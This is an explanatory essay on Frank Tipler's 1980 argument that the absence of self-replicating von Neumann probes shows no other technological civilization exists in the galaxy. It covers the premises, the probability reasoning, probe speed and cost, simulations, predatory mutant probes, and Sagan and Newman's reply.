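# Tipler's von Neumann probe argument against extraterrestrial intelligence

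## Tipler's argument, premise by premise

In 1980, the American physicist Frank Tipler published the von Neumann probe argument, a case against the existence of other technological civilizations in our galaxy. He reasoned that any civilization able to send radio messages between the stars could also build a spacecraft that copies itself from material at its destination and sends the copies on to further stars. Such a craft is now called a von Neumann probe. A few of them would multiply until they had visited every star in the Milky Way, within a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Since none is here, Tipler concluded that ours is the only technological civilization in the galaxy.

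### Radio searches, Hart's colonists and a machine that copies itself

Tipler was arguing against SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which in 1980 meant mainly listening for radio signals. The astronomer Frank Drake had made the first attempt in 1960, on two nearby stars, and heard nothing. What kept the searchers hopeful was a piece of arithmetic, the Drake equation:

n = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

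Here n is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that can communicate now. R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of planets per system on which life could exist. f_l is the chance that life begins on such a planet, f_i the chance that this life becomes intelligent, and f_c the chance that the intelligent species takes up interstellar communication. L is the number of years an average civilization lasts.

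Drake's own values for the first six factors, as the biologist Leonard Ornstein reported them in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), were 1, 1/2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Their product is one new civilization a year, so n equals L. If civilizations last 10,000 years, there are 10,000 of them. That result depends almost entirely on the three chances that Drake set at 1, for which Earth is the only known case. Leading evolutionary biologists, including Ernst Mayr and Theodosius Dobzhansky, thought the chance of intelligence was minute. Ornstein's own guess, which he called somewhat facetious, made a detection a trillion times less likely than Drake's figures did.

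The astronomer Michael Hart began *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) with the observation that there are no beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He sorted the possible explanations into four classes: interstellar travel is too hard, extraterrestrials chose not to come, they have not had time to get here, or they came but we do not see them here today.

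Hart rejected all four. He thought interstellar travel was feasible, since a nuclear-powered ship flying at a tenth of the speed of light would need to start with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he considered modest. He also thought there had been enough time. If settlers reached the hundred nearest stars and their colonies sent out ships in turn, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with pauses between voyages. The galaxy is some ten billion years old, so timing could explain the travellers' absence only if the first of them arose within the last two million years or so. A lack of interest in travel would explain Fact A only if it held for every species at every stage of its history. Hart concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist".

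Since 1977 writers have called this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, reviewed the recollections of people who were at the table and found that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence.

Hart's travellers were living beings in ships who slept through the voyage, lived for thousands of years, or raised their children on board. Some encyclopedia pages wrongly say he proposed a wave of self-copying probes. His paper mentions robots in only one sentence, as a possible crew for a ship full of frozen embryos, and they do not copy themselves.

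The idea of a self-copying machine came from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* appeared in 1966, after his death. It is not obvious that a machine can build another as complicated as itself, because a full description of the machine seems to need a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this problem by using the description twice. One part of the machine, the universal constructor, reads it as instructions and builds whatever it specifies. Another part copies it without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine, which can then repeat the process. The proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but it assumes an idealized world with ready-made parts and does not provide a design for a factory that could copy itself using material from asteroids.

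Tipler combined Hart's argument with von Neumann's machine in a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*. The magazine *Ciència* later ran a Catalan translation, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981). The payload of his probe is a universal constructor with human-level intelligence. On arrival, it looks for asteroids, comets or other debris, builds copies of itself and of the rocket that brought it, and launches them towards the nearest stars. It then explores the system and reports home. The original civilization pays only for the first few launches. As Ornstein observed, using machines instead of Hart's colonists also removes the expense of keeping people alive and the worry about their fragility.

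Tipler did not invent the probe. According to daviddarling.info, an online encyclopedia, he borrowed it from an earlier writer named Boyce. In the same year as Tipler's argument, Robert Freitas worked out the requirements for such a probe in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). Freitas wanted to use the probes to find other civilizations. Tipler's contribution was to treat the absence of probes as evidence against other civilizations.

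Gray recounts that in 1981 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin cited Tipler when he cut NASA's SETI funds for the following year. Proxmire argued that beings with the technology to signal would have developed interstellar travel and would already be in the solar system, nearly repeating a sentence from Tipler's paper. NASA restarted the programme, and the Senate ended it again in 1993.

### The premises

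Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A species that can signal between the stars has rockets and computers at least as good as ours, or soon will.
2. Such a species will go on to develop self-copying machines of human-level intelligence.
3. It will launch them as probes.
4. The probes and their descendants will cover the galaxy in less than 300 million years.
5. No such probe is in the solar system.
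6. So no such species arose in the galaxy early enough for its probes to have reached us.

Tipler supports the first premise with the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our own development is typical. SETI astronomers were already using this principle, since there is no reason to expect other species to use radio unless they know at least as much as we do. Tipler argued that if we may assume they discovered radio, we may also assume they developed rockets, which humans began to develop some 600 years before anyone suspected that radio waves existed. He applied the same reasoning to computers. Carl Sagan, the best-known advocate of SETI, had written that communicating with extraterrestrials would require nearly intelligent computers, and NASA's search plans called for very advanced data processing.

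Tipler argues that astronomers who reject the principle of mediocrity to avoid the conclusion that other civilizations would send probes also give up their reason to listen for signals.

But the principle of mediocrity does not support the second premise by itself. Humans have radio telescopes but no von Neumann probes, so a species typical of us as we are now would have no probes either. Tipler therefore relied on a forecast. He assumed that other intelligent species would develop, in the English wording that Gray quotes, "a self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level", because experts expected one on Earth within a hundred years. His notes show that the support for this was thin. The experts had given opinions on when computers would match human intelligence. None of the works he cited for the date explicitly mentioned self-copying machines, and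 Tipler used the date for human-level computers as a rough estimate of when such machines would arrive.

A shorter version of the paper, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981), drew many letters to the magazine *Physics Today*, and one of them disputed this premise. Jonathan Katz of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that no existing machine was at all intelligent, and that none was any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. The first claim is much harder to defend now, but the second has held up better, since nobody has yet built a machine capable of what Katz called "turning rocks into rockets". The exact date of such a machine matters less than Tipler's or Katz's tone suggests, because the argument covers hundreds of millions of years, and a species could build its constructor ten thousand years late without weakening it. The argument would be weaker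 if someone proved that no such machine can work outside the idealized case, or gave a reason why species never last long enough to build one.

Tipler again appealed to mediocrity for the third premise, arguing that living things on Earth spread wherever they can and that almost any reason to send messages is also a reason to send a probe. He based the fourth on ordinary chemical rockets, which would take about 300 million years to cross the galaxy at three ten-thousandths of the speed of light. He based the fifth on the lack of any sighting, which he called a fact, with a question mark in brackets after the word.

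Gray classifies the argument as a reductio ad absurdum: assume that the others exist, derive that they are here, observe that they are not. Such an argument shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Tipler rejected the assumption that the others exist, while his critics were more inclined to reject the assumption that they resemble us. John Daugman of Harvard professed surprise that Tipler had not also concluded that extraterrestrials drive Chevys and belong to the Southern Baptist Church. The assumption of resemblance, or mediocrity, is a reasonable guess about what a typical species does, and premises 3 and 4 are easier to satisfy because they require only that at least one species behave as they describe. To go further and conclude that there are no others at all, Tipler needed nearly all of them to behave this way.

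### From no probes to one chance in a hundred billion

Even if every premise holds, the sixth line excludes only old civilizations. One that launched its first probe a million years ago from the far side of the galaxy could still exist today. Tipler used probability to get from "none arose early" to "none exists".

He took the five middle factors of the Drake equation as the chance P that a given star system produces a communicating civilization:

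P = f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c

Tipler allowed about five billion years for a technological species to evolve, roughly what it took on Earth, and another 300 million for its probes to spread. Every system older than 5.3 billion years has therefore had time to send a probe here. He accepted an age of 11 to 18 billion years for the galaxy and put the number N of such systems at about 10^11, close to the total number of stars in the galaxy. Since none of them has sent a probe, he wrote, the probability P that a system produces such a species is at most 1/N, or 10^-11.

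The next step takes out the astronomy. If one star in ten has planets, and each of those has one habitable planet, then

f_l × f_i × f_c ≤ 10^-11 / (0.1 × 1) = 10^-10

Drake had put this product at 1. Tipler put it at no more than one in ten billion, without using any biology. He multiplied P by the 10^11 stars in the galaxy and got at most one civilization, which he took to be ours. If anything, later astronomy has strengthened this part of his argument. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) count about 2.5 × 10^11 stars in the Milky Way and describe planetary systems as relatively common. If nearly every star has planets and the other inputs stay the same, Tipler's upper limit on the product drops by a factor of ten or more.

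John Willburn, who worked at the US Army's Electronic Proving Ground, thought the step was circular. He argued in his letter that 1/N is the chance of finding a civilization on the first try when exactly one of N systems has produced one, not the chance that a given system produces one. Equating the two assumes from the start that there is only one civilization, when, he wrote, many more might have evolved. He also thought it unreasonable that the chance in Tipler's formula approaches zero as N grows.

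Tipler replied in the same issue that Willburn had missed what follows from the premises. If they are right, any such civilization would already have contacted us, so the chance of finding it is 1. The lack of contact therefore means that we have in effect sampled N systems that could have produced such a civilization, and none did.

Tipler was right on the main charge, because he infers the rarity of civilizations from an observation and his premises and does not assume it. His estimate should also fall as N grows, since a longer run of failures is stronger evidence that success is rare. But Willburn had a point about the last line. Multiplying P by the number of stars gives one because Tipler set P at 1/N and took N to be about the number of stars. A galaxy of a thousand stars would have given the same answer. The Sun, at 4.6 billion years old, is too young to be among the N systems, so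 the "one" is not us and our existence never entered the calculation.

A further problem with 1/N is that it is not really an upper limit. If each of N independent systems has a chance P of producing a probe-launching civilization, the chance that none does is (1 − P)^N, or very nearly e^(−PN). If P is exactly 1/N, this is e^(−1), or about 37%, so silence would not be surprising. The usual way to set an upper limit is to raise P until the observed result would have had only a 5% chance, which happens when PN = −ln 0.05, or almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound is thus 3/N, or 3 × 10^-11 per system, and 3 × 10^-10 for the product of life, intelligence and communication. Still, 1/N is a reasonable best guess, and Tipler described it in his reply as the "best statistical guess".

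This threefold difference hardly matters for the biology, since the chance is tiny either way, but it does matter for the paper's title. "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings are at most very few" would have been fair, because a rate of 3 × 10^-11 across 10^11 stars leaves room for a few other civilizations. They could be in systems too young to be in the sample, or they could have started so recently that their probes are still on the way.

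The argument has a larger gap if civilizations tend to die young. Tipler considered the case in which every species loses interest or destroys itself within a century of taking up radio, before it can build a probe. He multiplied an optimistic estimate of Sagan's, one new civilization every ten years, by a lifetime of 100 years and got ten civilizations in the galaxy at a time. He called that essentially the same result as one, and for a radio astronomer it nearly is. But one new civilization every ten years for ten billion years makes a billion civilizations, all but a few of them dead. Intelligence is common in that galaxy, and the bound of 10^-10 is false. We would see no probes either in that galaxy or in one where intelligence is rare.

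The same holds for civilizations that survive and stay at home. The N silent systems limit only the chance that a communicating civilization arises multiplied by the chance q that it launches probes. If q is 1, the expected number of civilizations in the older systems is at most 3. In general it is at most 3/q, so if one in a hundred launches probes, the silence is compatible with 300 civilizations. Michael Gerver of the Plasma Fusion Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could easily believe that the chance of any species spending 30 billion dollars on a project with benefits ten thousand years away was below 10^-10, in which case every habitable planet in the galaxy might have its own intelligent species. At q = 10^-10, the bound is 3 × 10^10, more than the 10^10 habitable planets that Tipler's own figures allow, so it no longer excludes anything.

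Gerver's value for q is extreme. By the same formula, and at the same 5% level, a galaxy with a thousand civilizations could contain no probes only if each civilization had less than about a 0.3% chance of ever launching one. This quantifies Hart's point about motives. A general reluctance to build such machines is not enough, because if one civilization in a hundred overcame it, at least one of the thousand would almost certainly have launched a probe.

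## How fast and how cheaply probes could fill the galaxy

Tipler's fourth premise, that probes would cover the galaxy in less than 300 million years, depends on how fast they spread and whether they miss any stars.

### Flying and copying

A von Neumann probe moves only part of the time, because every flight is followed by a stop for copying. If neighbouring stars are a distance d apart, the flight speed is v and the replication time is T, each step outward takes d/v years of flight and T years of building. The frontier therefore advances at

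expansion speed = d / (d/v + T)

Tipler assumed that probes travel a distance d of 5 light-years between stars, and he considered two cases. In the fast one, probes fly at 5% of the speed of light and take 100 years to copy themselves. The flight also takes 100 years, so the frontier advances 5 light-years every 200 years, or 0.025 light-years a year. At that speed it crosses the galaxy, about 100,000 light-years wide, in 4 million years.

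The fourth premise is based on the slow case, in which probes use chemical rockets. At 0.0003 of the speed of light, a single flight takes almost 17,000 years, so a century of copying on arrival barely slows the expansion. Crossing the galaxy takes about 330 million years, which Tipler rounded down.

A better engine therefore shortens the crossing much more for the slow probe than for the fast one. Doubling the fast probe's speed to a tenth of light speed cuts the crossing only from 4 million years to 3 million, because the probe still spends a century at each stop. Even at the speed of light, the crossing would take 2.1 million years.

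Nobody knows how long a probe would take to copy itself. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, assumed 500 years to build a factory and another 500 for each copy. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expected a few years at most. If replication takes 1,000 years, the crossing time in Tipler's fast case rises to 22 million years. Longer flights between stops would remove much of that delay. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, also assumed 1,000 years for copying, but let probes fly up to 100 light-years at a time. At 1% of light speed, a 100-light-year flight lasts 10,000 years, so the frontier moves at ten elevenths of the flight speed and the probes cover the galaxy in about 10 million years.

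The disagreement over T matters less than it seems. Crossing the galaxy in steps of 5 light-years takes 20,000 steps, so the crossing would last 5 billion years only if each step took 250,000 years. None of these authors proposes a replication time anywhere near that long.

Exponential growth, on the other hand, contributes less speed than people tend to assume. Ellery calculated that if every probe builds two copies, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes, more than one for each star. But 24 steps of 5 light-years reach only 120 light-years from home, and by Barlow's count there are only about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth. The probes run out of nearby stars long before the 24th generation, and from then on the distance sets the pace. (Ellery's own estimate of about a million years for the galaxy does rest on the flight time.)

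### Three billion dollars

Fast probes are expensive. Tipler cited Project Orion, a design for a ship propelled by nuclear explosions. It would reach about 3% of light speed and cost 3 trillion dollars, roughly the gross national product of the United States at the time. Nearly all of that would pay for deuterium fuel.

Tipler's solution was to send the first probe slowly. A chemical rocket can swing past Jupiter, fall towards the Sun and fire again at its closest approach, which lets it leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres a second. The rocket carries a von Neumann machine and the plans for a much faster ship. More than ten thousand years later, the machine arrives at a nearby star, mines fuel there, and builds several probes that fly at a tenth of light speed. Those probes then build more like themselves. The costly fuel comes from a star system that the home civilization could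 not otherwise have exploited.

Tipler estimated that a slow probe would cost less than $1 billion. He thought three launches would make it nearly certain that at least one probe arrived and copied itself, so exploring the galaxy would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. He admitted that no report would come back for 10,000 years.

Tipler's cost estimate had risen by 1982, when he answered his critics in *Physics Today*. He now assumed a payload of 1,000 tons and a speed of 30 kilometres a second, and estimated that each probe would cost 3 billion dollars if launched from the outer solar system or 30 billion if launched from the ground. A ground launch would need 100,000 times the mass of the payload, or 100 million tons, nearly all of it fuel. Thirty billion dollars then works out at 30 cents a kilogram, which covers only the fuel. Tipler left out other costs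 because he assumed that von Neumann machines would build the hardware, and that people would already have developed such machines for other purposes.

In a letter to the magazine, Frank Drake objected to the wait. He could not imagine promoting a mission that took more than about 100 years to give results, which would require flying at a tenth of the speed of light. With its mining equipment, factory and means of braking, the probe would weigh at least hundreds of tons and carry about 10^21 joules of kinetic energy. If a tenth of the energy spent became kinetic energy, the launch would take 10^22 joules, as much as the United States produced from all sources in a century. Drake thought any civilization would find better uses for that energy, such as building cities on the oceans.

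Tipler replied that his plan involved no such launch. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a probe travelling at 30 kilometres a second would have a millionth of the kinetic energy Drake had calculated. A civilization that did want a fast probe would power it directly with fusion fuel instead of drawing on the power grid. He estimated that this would cost 10^14 dollars at the prices of the time. But raw materials had been getting cheaper relative to wages for two centuries, and if that continued for another 400 years, the same probe would cost 10^11 dollars. A society spread across its solar system, with 10 to 100 times as many people, could afford this about as easily as the United States of 1982, with its defence budget of 200 billion dollars, could afford 1 to 100 billion.

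Tipler accepted Drake's figure of 10^21 joules, so the two men disagreed about the price rather than the physics. A forecast that prices will fall a thousandfold over four centuries is weak evidence. The slow launch removes Drake's energy objection without relying on that forecast, but it doesn't address his doubt about motives, namely whether anyone would pay for results so far in the future.

Valdes and Freitas compared replicating probes with ordinary ones, and their results count against Tipler's argument. They assumed that a replicating probe costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. For the nearest thousand stars or so, ordinary probes that each visit one star send back information sooner. If each ordinary probe tours many stars, they remain competitive up to about a million stars, or a distance of 1,000 light-years. A civilization curious only about its neighbourhood therefore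 has no economic reason to build a von Neumann probe.

### Reaching every star

The expansion speed determines how soon the frontier could reach a given place, but not whether the probes visit every star behind it. Several researchers have run simulations to try to find out.

In 2007 Rasmus Bjørk modelled a search without self-replication. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration*, report that his eight probes, each carrying eight smaller ones and flying at a tenth of light speed, needed 292 million years to explore about 4% of the galaxy. At that rate, exploring the whole galaxy would take over 7 billion years. The probes were fast enough, but there were far too few of them. With 200 probes, the same 4% took 15 million years.

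Probes can also gain speed without using fuel by passing close to a moving star and picking up a little of its motion, as Voyager did with the planets. This is called a slingshot. Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching (2012), in *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales*, simulated one probe travelling past a million stars, starting at roughly Voyager's speed of 0.00003 of light speed. The trip took 400 million years with slingshots, compared with 45 billion years, longer than the age of the universe, under the probe's own power. Scaled up to the whole galaxy, the trip would take more than 10^13 years even with slingshots, so exploring the galaxy would require more than one probe.

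Nicholson and Forgan then let the probes copy themselves, in a box of 200,000 stars. Copying cut the exploration time from about 10 billion years to between 5 and 10 million under powered flight, and from 100 million years to 1 million with slingshots. It saved much more time than the choice of route did. The last 1% of stars took disproportionately long because the first probe to claim a star kept all others away, even closer ones. This delay came from a flaw in the simulation's rule for claiming stars, and a better rule would remove it.

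Extrapolating the simulations to the whole galaxy gave about 100 million years for powered flight and 10 million with slingshots. The first figure cannot be right. At 0.00003 of light speed, a probe needs 3.3 billion years to travel 100,000 light-years, however many copies it makes. The extrapolation was based on the number of stars in a compact box, but the galaxy is a wide, thin disc. The slingshot figure is possible, since those probes gradually reach about 1% of light speed, but it applies to a different kind of probe from Tipler's. The simulated probes never stop. They gather material from the thin gas between the stars and build their copies in flight without losing time, whereas a probe that stops to mine an asteroid loses the speed it has gained. The simulations show that copying solves Bjørk's problem of numbers, but they give no reason to replace Tipler's 300 million years with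 a shorter time for a slow probe that has to stop.

Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that an expansion could stop before it filled the galaxy. Wiley (2011) describes his model in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. It borrows from percolation theory, the mathematics of how a fluid seeps through a porous material. Each new colony has a probability P of being the kind that founds further colonies; otherwise it never founds any. Landis set P at one third and assumed that each colony had about five neighbours within reach. If P is below a critical value, colonies that don't expand eventually surround all the others, and the expansion ends. Above that value, the expansion continues indefinitely but leaves pockets that nobody ever enters, and the Earth could be in one.

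Wiley objected that no colony stays the same forever, and changed the model in two ways. In one version, colonies die after a while, leaving gaps in the enclosing shell through which colonizers escape. In the other, each colony has a small chance at every step of changing its mind about whether to colonize. With P still at one third, both versions filled the simulated space. But if colonies die too soon, the whole civilization disappears before it has spread. Changes of mind don't carry this risk, and any chance of them above zero is enough to fill the space eventually.

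Barlow's objection makes empty pockets a poor explanation for the absence of probes, though they remain a fair explanation for the absence of colonists. His factories can send probes to any star within 100 light-years and can detect unexplored regions. With some 15,000 stars in range instead of five, a shell could keep probes out of a region only if all but a tiny fraction of the factories had stopped launching. Landis was modelling settlers, whose descendants may well lose interest in moving on. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, draws the same distinction between settlers and probes. He also cites a 2019 model with moving stars and short-lived settlements in which the Earth could again lie in an unvisited region.

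### Probes that eat probes

In a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that a copying error would eventually destroy some probe's ability to recognize its own kind. It would then begin to cannibalize other probes, they wrote, since a finished probe is a better source of refined metal than an asteroid. They added that ruling out such errors completely would take infinite energy. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand raised the same objection in 2005, arguing that predatory probes would hold back the expansion and that food webs of probes might form.

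The point about infinite energy proves little, because a probe does not have to be infallible. Engineers can make undetected errors as rare as they like by storing several copies of the plans with error-correcting codes, though this takes more memory. Ellery adds that evolution has little time to act in 24 generations, but that number is far too low, for the reason given above. A line of probes that crosses the galaxy in steps of 5 light-years goes through 20,000 generations, and even Barlow's longer flights require about 1,000. It is safer to assume that a few predators do appear.

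Wiley asked whether predators could catch the healthy probes. Those at the frontier are already leaving at full speed in every direction, and a predator has to stop and build copies just as they do. A predator that arises east of the home star can never overtake the probes that went west, but it can cut off the region behind it, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. If predators arose independently on all sides, early enough, their shadows would join up and confine the expansion. Wiley answered that the probes of other civilizations would fill the gaps. This reply depends on the galaxy being full of civilizations, so it doesn't answer someone who thinks there have been only two or three.

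Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, asked what becomes of the predators themselves. The Lotka-Volterra equations are the standard description of two populations of which one eats the other. In the usual form the predators starve when prey is scarce, the prey recovers, and both numbers rise and fall in cycles. An earlier model of predatory probes had used that form. Chen and colleagues noticed that a mutant probe would still know how to mine asteroids, so it would not starve. With x original probes and y predators, their equations are

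dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the rate at which the originals copy themselves, β measures their losses to predators, and B is the rate at which they mutate into predators. The predators gain from eating at a rate set by δ, break down at rate γ, and build copies from ordinary rock at rate A. If A is larger than γ, the predators multiply even with nothing to eat. Once there are more than (α − B)/β predators, the originals decline, and they never recover because the predators keep increasing. The predators replace the originals and grow about as fast as the originals would have.

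Which kind of probe arrives makes no difference to Tipler's argument. The equations leave out space, so they cannot show that predators would keep travelling. But a mutant that stayed in one system would not advance the frontier, and the probes still spreading would be the ones that travel. Predators could stop the expansion only if they killed the healthy probes on every side and then stopped travelling themselves.

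### Whether anyone can build one

All of these estimates assume that a self-replicating probe can be built, which Katz thought in 1982 was unjustified. He compared it to antigravity and faster-than-light travel, which people had also long predicted in vain. The comparison was unfair because life copies itself, as he himself pointed out, so no law of nature forbids self-replication. His stronger objection concerned how small a self-sufficient industry can be. A space colony that could maintain and reproduce itself might need 100 people on an optimistic guess, but Katz guessed a thousand times as many. A modern computer depends on a large part of the world's industry, and a probe would have to carry, or build on arrival, everything that its own parts depend on.

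Engineers call this requirement closure, and exponential growth requires it to be complete. If a probe can make all of its parts except its computer chips, and sets out with enough chips for a thousand probes, it can never have more than a thousand descendants, however they divide the chips.

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, designed his machine for closure, the ability to make all of its own parts. He reasons that miners, printers and assembly robots are all arrangements of electric motors under electronic control, so a machine that can make motors and electronics from asteroid material can make the rest. He chose vacuum tubes over silicon chips because tubes need only a handful of materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, while chips need an exceptionally clean and exact manufacturing process. Because tubes are bulky, he proposes wiring them as analogue neural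 networks instead of digital computers.

By 2022 his group had 3D-printed a working prototype of an electric motor, except for its wire coils, but still assembled it partly by hand. They had melted aluminium directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and plastic in one piece, and had used an earlier printed motor with printed gears to demonstrate the simple self-assembly of two jointed panels. They had not yet printed a vacuum tube. The best-known related project is RepRap, a 3D printer that can make many of its own plastic parts.

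In 2025 Ellery still called self-replication a near-term capability. The motor is progress on a part that every self-replicating machine would need. But the word "imminent" in his earlier title is hard to justify from these demonstrations, because none of them started with raw rock and produced a second working machine.

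## Whether a civilization would build them: Sagan and Newman's reply

Even if probes work and are cheap, some civilization must choose to launch one. Tipler assumed that one would, and he defended this premise by reviewing the reasons for exchanging radio signals with other species and arguing that almost all of them are also reasons to send probes.

### Reasons to launch

A species might build probes to talk to its neighbours. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed sending a probe that would pick up local radio traffic and repeat it to the senders, so that nobody had to guess the right frequency. Tipler's probe could also build things on arrival. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his suggestion of a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across, in orbit around the other species' planet.

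If the species wants knowledge, radio is a poor way to get it. The first technological species in the galaxy might signal for millions of years before anyone answered, and learn nothing in the meantime. Even if a second species arose at the same time, Tipler estimated only a one-in-a-million chance that it would live within 100 light-years. Probes would report on other stars whether or not anyone lived there, and would also find intelligent species that had never taken up radio. Tipler used Mars as an example. When many people still believed in Martians, the Harvard astronomer W. H. Pickering proposed signalling to them with an enormous mirror, but humans eventually sent spacecraft to Mars instead.

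The physicist Philip Morrison, another advocate of SETI, had imagined that a species might one day fly to a star whose inhabitants it had already contacted by radio. Tipler replied that a single flight of this kind would be enough to bring about the exploration of the whole galaxy as a by-product, because the probe could stop on the way, copy itself, refuel and continue. On a 100-light-year journey at a tenth of light speed, a stop of 100 years would add 10% to the travel time.

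Tipler also gave a biological reason. Every living thing on Earth has a phase in which it spreads into new environments, because natural selection favours this, and he expected the same of at least some groups within any intelligent species. Colonies around other stars would let a species survive a nuclear war or the death of its own star. Ellery adds the advantage of arriving first. Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) describes Gregory Matloff's suggestions, which include sending the builders' biological material or computer copies of their minds.

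The biological reason fits Hart's colonists better than Tipler's machines. Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos agreed that humans might well be the galaxy's first technological species. But in a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, they asked why any product of Darwinian evolution would give the galaxy to machines when the same technology could carry its own genes there. Tipler would answer that the probes can do both, since a universal constructor could synthesize a fertilized egg and robots could raise the child. But a species might want descendants around other stars and still not want machines to produce them.

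Some species may die out or lose interest within the century that Tipler allowed for building a probe. But once launched, the probes carry on without the species that built them, so it needs the motive only once. Wiley thought that it might take 200 to 500 years of technological progress to reach a launch. That gives a species more time to die out or lose interest than Tipler's century does, but it is still short for a civilization.

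### Ten thousand years without a result

Frank Drake thought the argument's basic weakness was Tipler's readiness "to assume the possible to be the inevitable". Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, applied this criticism to the wait for results, asking whether biological beings would plan an expedition that yielded nothing for 1,000 to 10,000 years. Individuals who lived that long might be patient enough, but Benford doubted that evolution could produce them. If they reproduced often, they would overrun their planet, and if they reproduced rarely, they would probably evolve too slowly to have become intelligent by now. A society of shorter-lived beings would therefore have to plan ten to a hundred lifetimes ahead, and Benford knew of no human research programme that had done so.

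Gerver put the chance of a launch below 10^-10 because governments were reluctant to spend 30 billion dollars on controlled fusion or high-energy physics, even though these promised interesting results in 10 or 20 years.

Both men were picturing a society that pays a large sum and expects a report in return. That describes a space agency in 1982 fairly well, but a civilization could have other motives. People who want their descendants to outlive the Sun do not need a report. The cost may also fall enough for a private group in a rich civilization to afford the launch, if von Neumann machines already exist for other purposes, as Tipler assumed. Wiley also suggests that technological species may turn into computerized ones, which would not be subject to Benford's limit on lifespans and could explore and colonize in the same ships. The long wait is a good reason to expect few launches, but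 it does little to rule them out entirely.

### A galaxy turned into probes

In "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983), Carl Sagan and William Newman gave a different reason for not sending probes: the machines are too dangerous to build. The title refers to solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists. They thought it similarly self-centred to suppose that only our species had developed technology.

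Wiley reports Sagan and Newman's argument that a mutation might cause the probes to wipe out the world that built them, or to overcome any limit on their numbers. In the second case the probes would multiply like a cancer until they had converted all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Sagan and Newman concluded that a wise and cautious civilization would foresee this and never build one, whereas Tipler had concluded that no such civilizations existed. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) adds that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler had, and argued that such machines would by now have consumed so much of the galaxy that we could not fail to notice.

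The arithmetic of unchecked copying is easy to reproduce. Tipler's probe weighs 1,000 tons, or 10^6 kilograms, and the galaxy contains about 10^11 stars, which we can take to weigh as much as the Sun, 2 × 10^30 kilograms each. The ratio is

(10^11 × 2 × 10^30) / 10^6 = 2 × 10^35 ≈ 2^117

so 117 doublings would turn one probe into the mass of all the stars. At a century per doubling, that takes 11,700 years. If the machines can use only elements heavier than helium, which make up about 2% of a star like the Sun, they need five or six doublings fewer.

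But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no probe could reach most of this matter in 11,700 years. Once the machines had used up the matter nearby, they would have to travel for more, and the expansion speed would limit their growth, as it limits ordinary exploration. Sagan and Newman's faster copying could at most halve the 4 million years Tipler's fast probes need, since the rest is flight time.

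The danger is more immediate at home, where distances are short. A single probe and its copies would match the Earth's mass, 6 × 10^24 kilograms, after about 62 doublings. That would take 6,200 years at a century per doubling, but less than two centuries at three years per doubling, which is in line with Ellery's estimate that copying takes a few years at most. The machines would be easy to overlook for about half that time, because after 30 doublings they would together weigh only as much as an asteroid ten kilometres across.

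This supports the fear that the machines could destroy their makers, but it also means a civilization would give up more by choosing not to build them. A civilization that uses self-copying machines to mine its own asteroids runs the risk before it launches anything to the stars. To be safe, it would have to learn to control the machines or give them up altogether, even in industry. If it learned to control them at home, it would have less reason to fear sending them away, though it could no longer watch them.

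Benford had raised the same danger a year before Sagan and Newman, and proposed limiting the probes' range rather than banning them completely. He wrote that cosmic rays would alter the machines' instructions, and that one might even return home and try to destroy its makers' biosphere. A society capable of planning for thousands of years would therefore keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light-years. He imagined that the galaxy might contain thousands of such "spheres of self-interest", with little overlap.

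That number is too high for his purpose. The galaxy's disc has the same area as only 2,500 circles with a radius of 1,000 light-years. With thousands of these circles and little overlap, the Earth would probably lie inside one, and we would again have to explain the absence of probes. With a few hundred, we would most likely be outside them all. Benford's limit also works only if the probes stay within it for as long as they exist, so it depends on solving the control problem that led him to propose it.

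### Keeping the copies under control

Tipler acknowledged in his original paper that an imperfect copy might lack the program that kept its parent under control. But he argued that engineers could integrate this program so closely with the others that a copy without it would not work, much as biologists restricted the cells they used in genetic engineering. The probes could also found colonies of their makers wherever they went, and the colonists could destroy any machine that escaped control. This would protect only the systems that had colonies, and nothing would make a stray probe build one.

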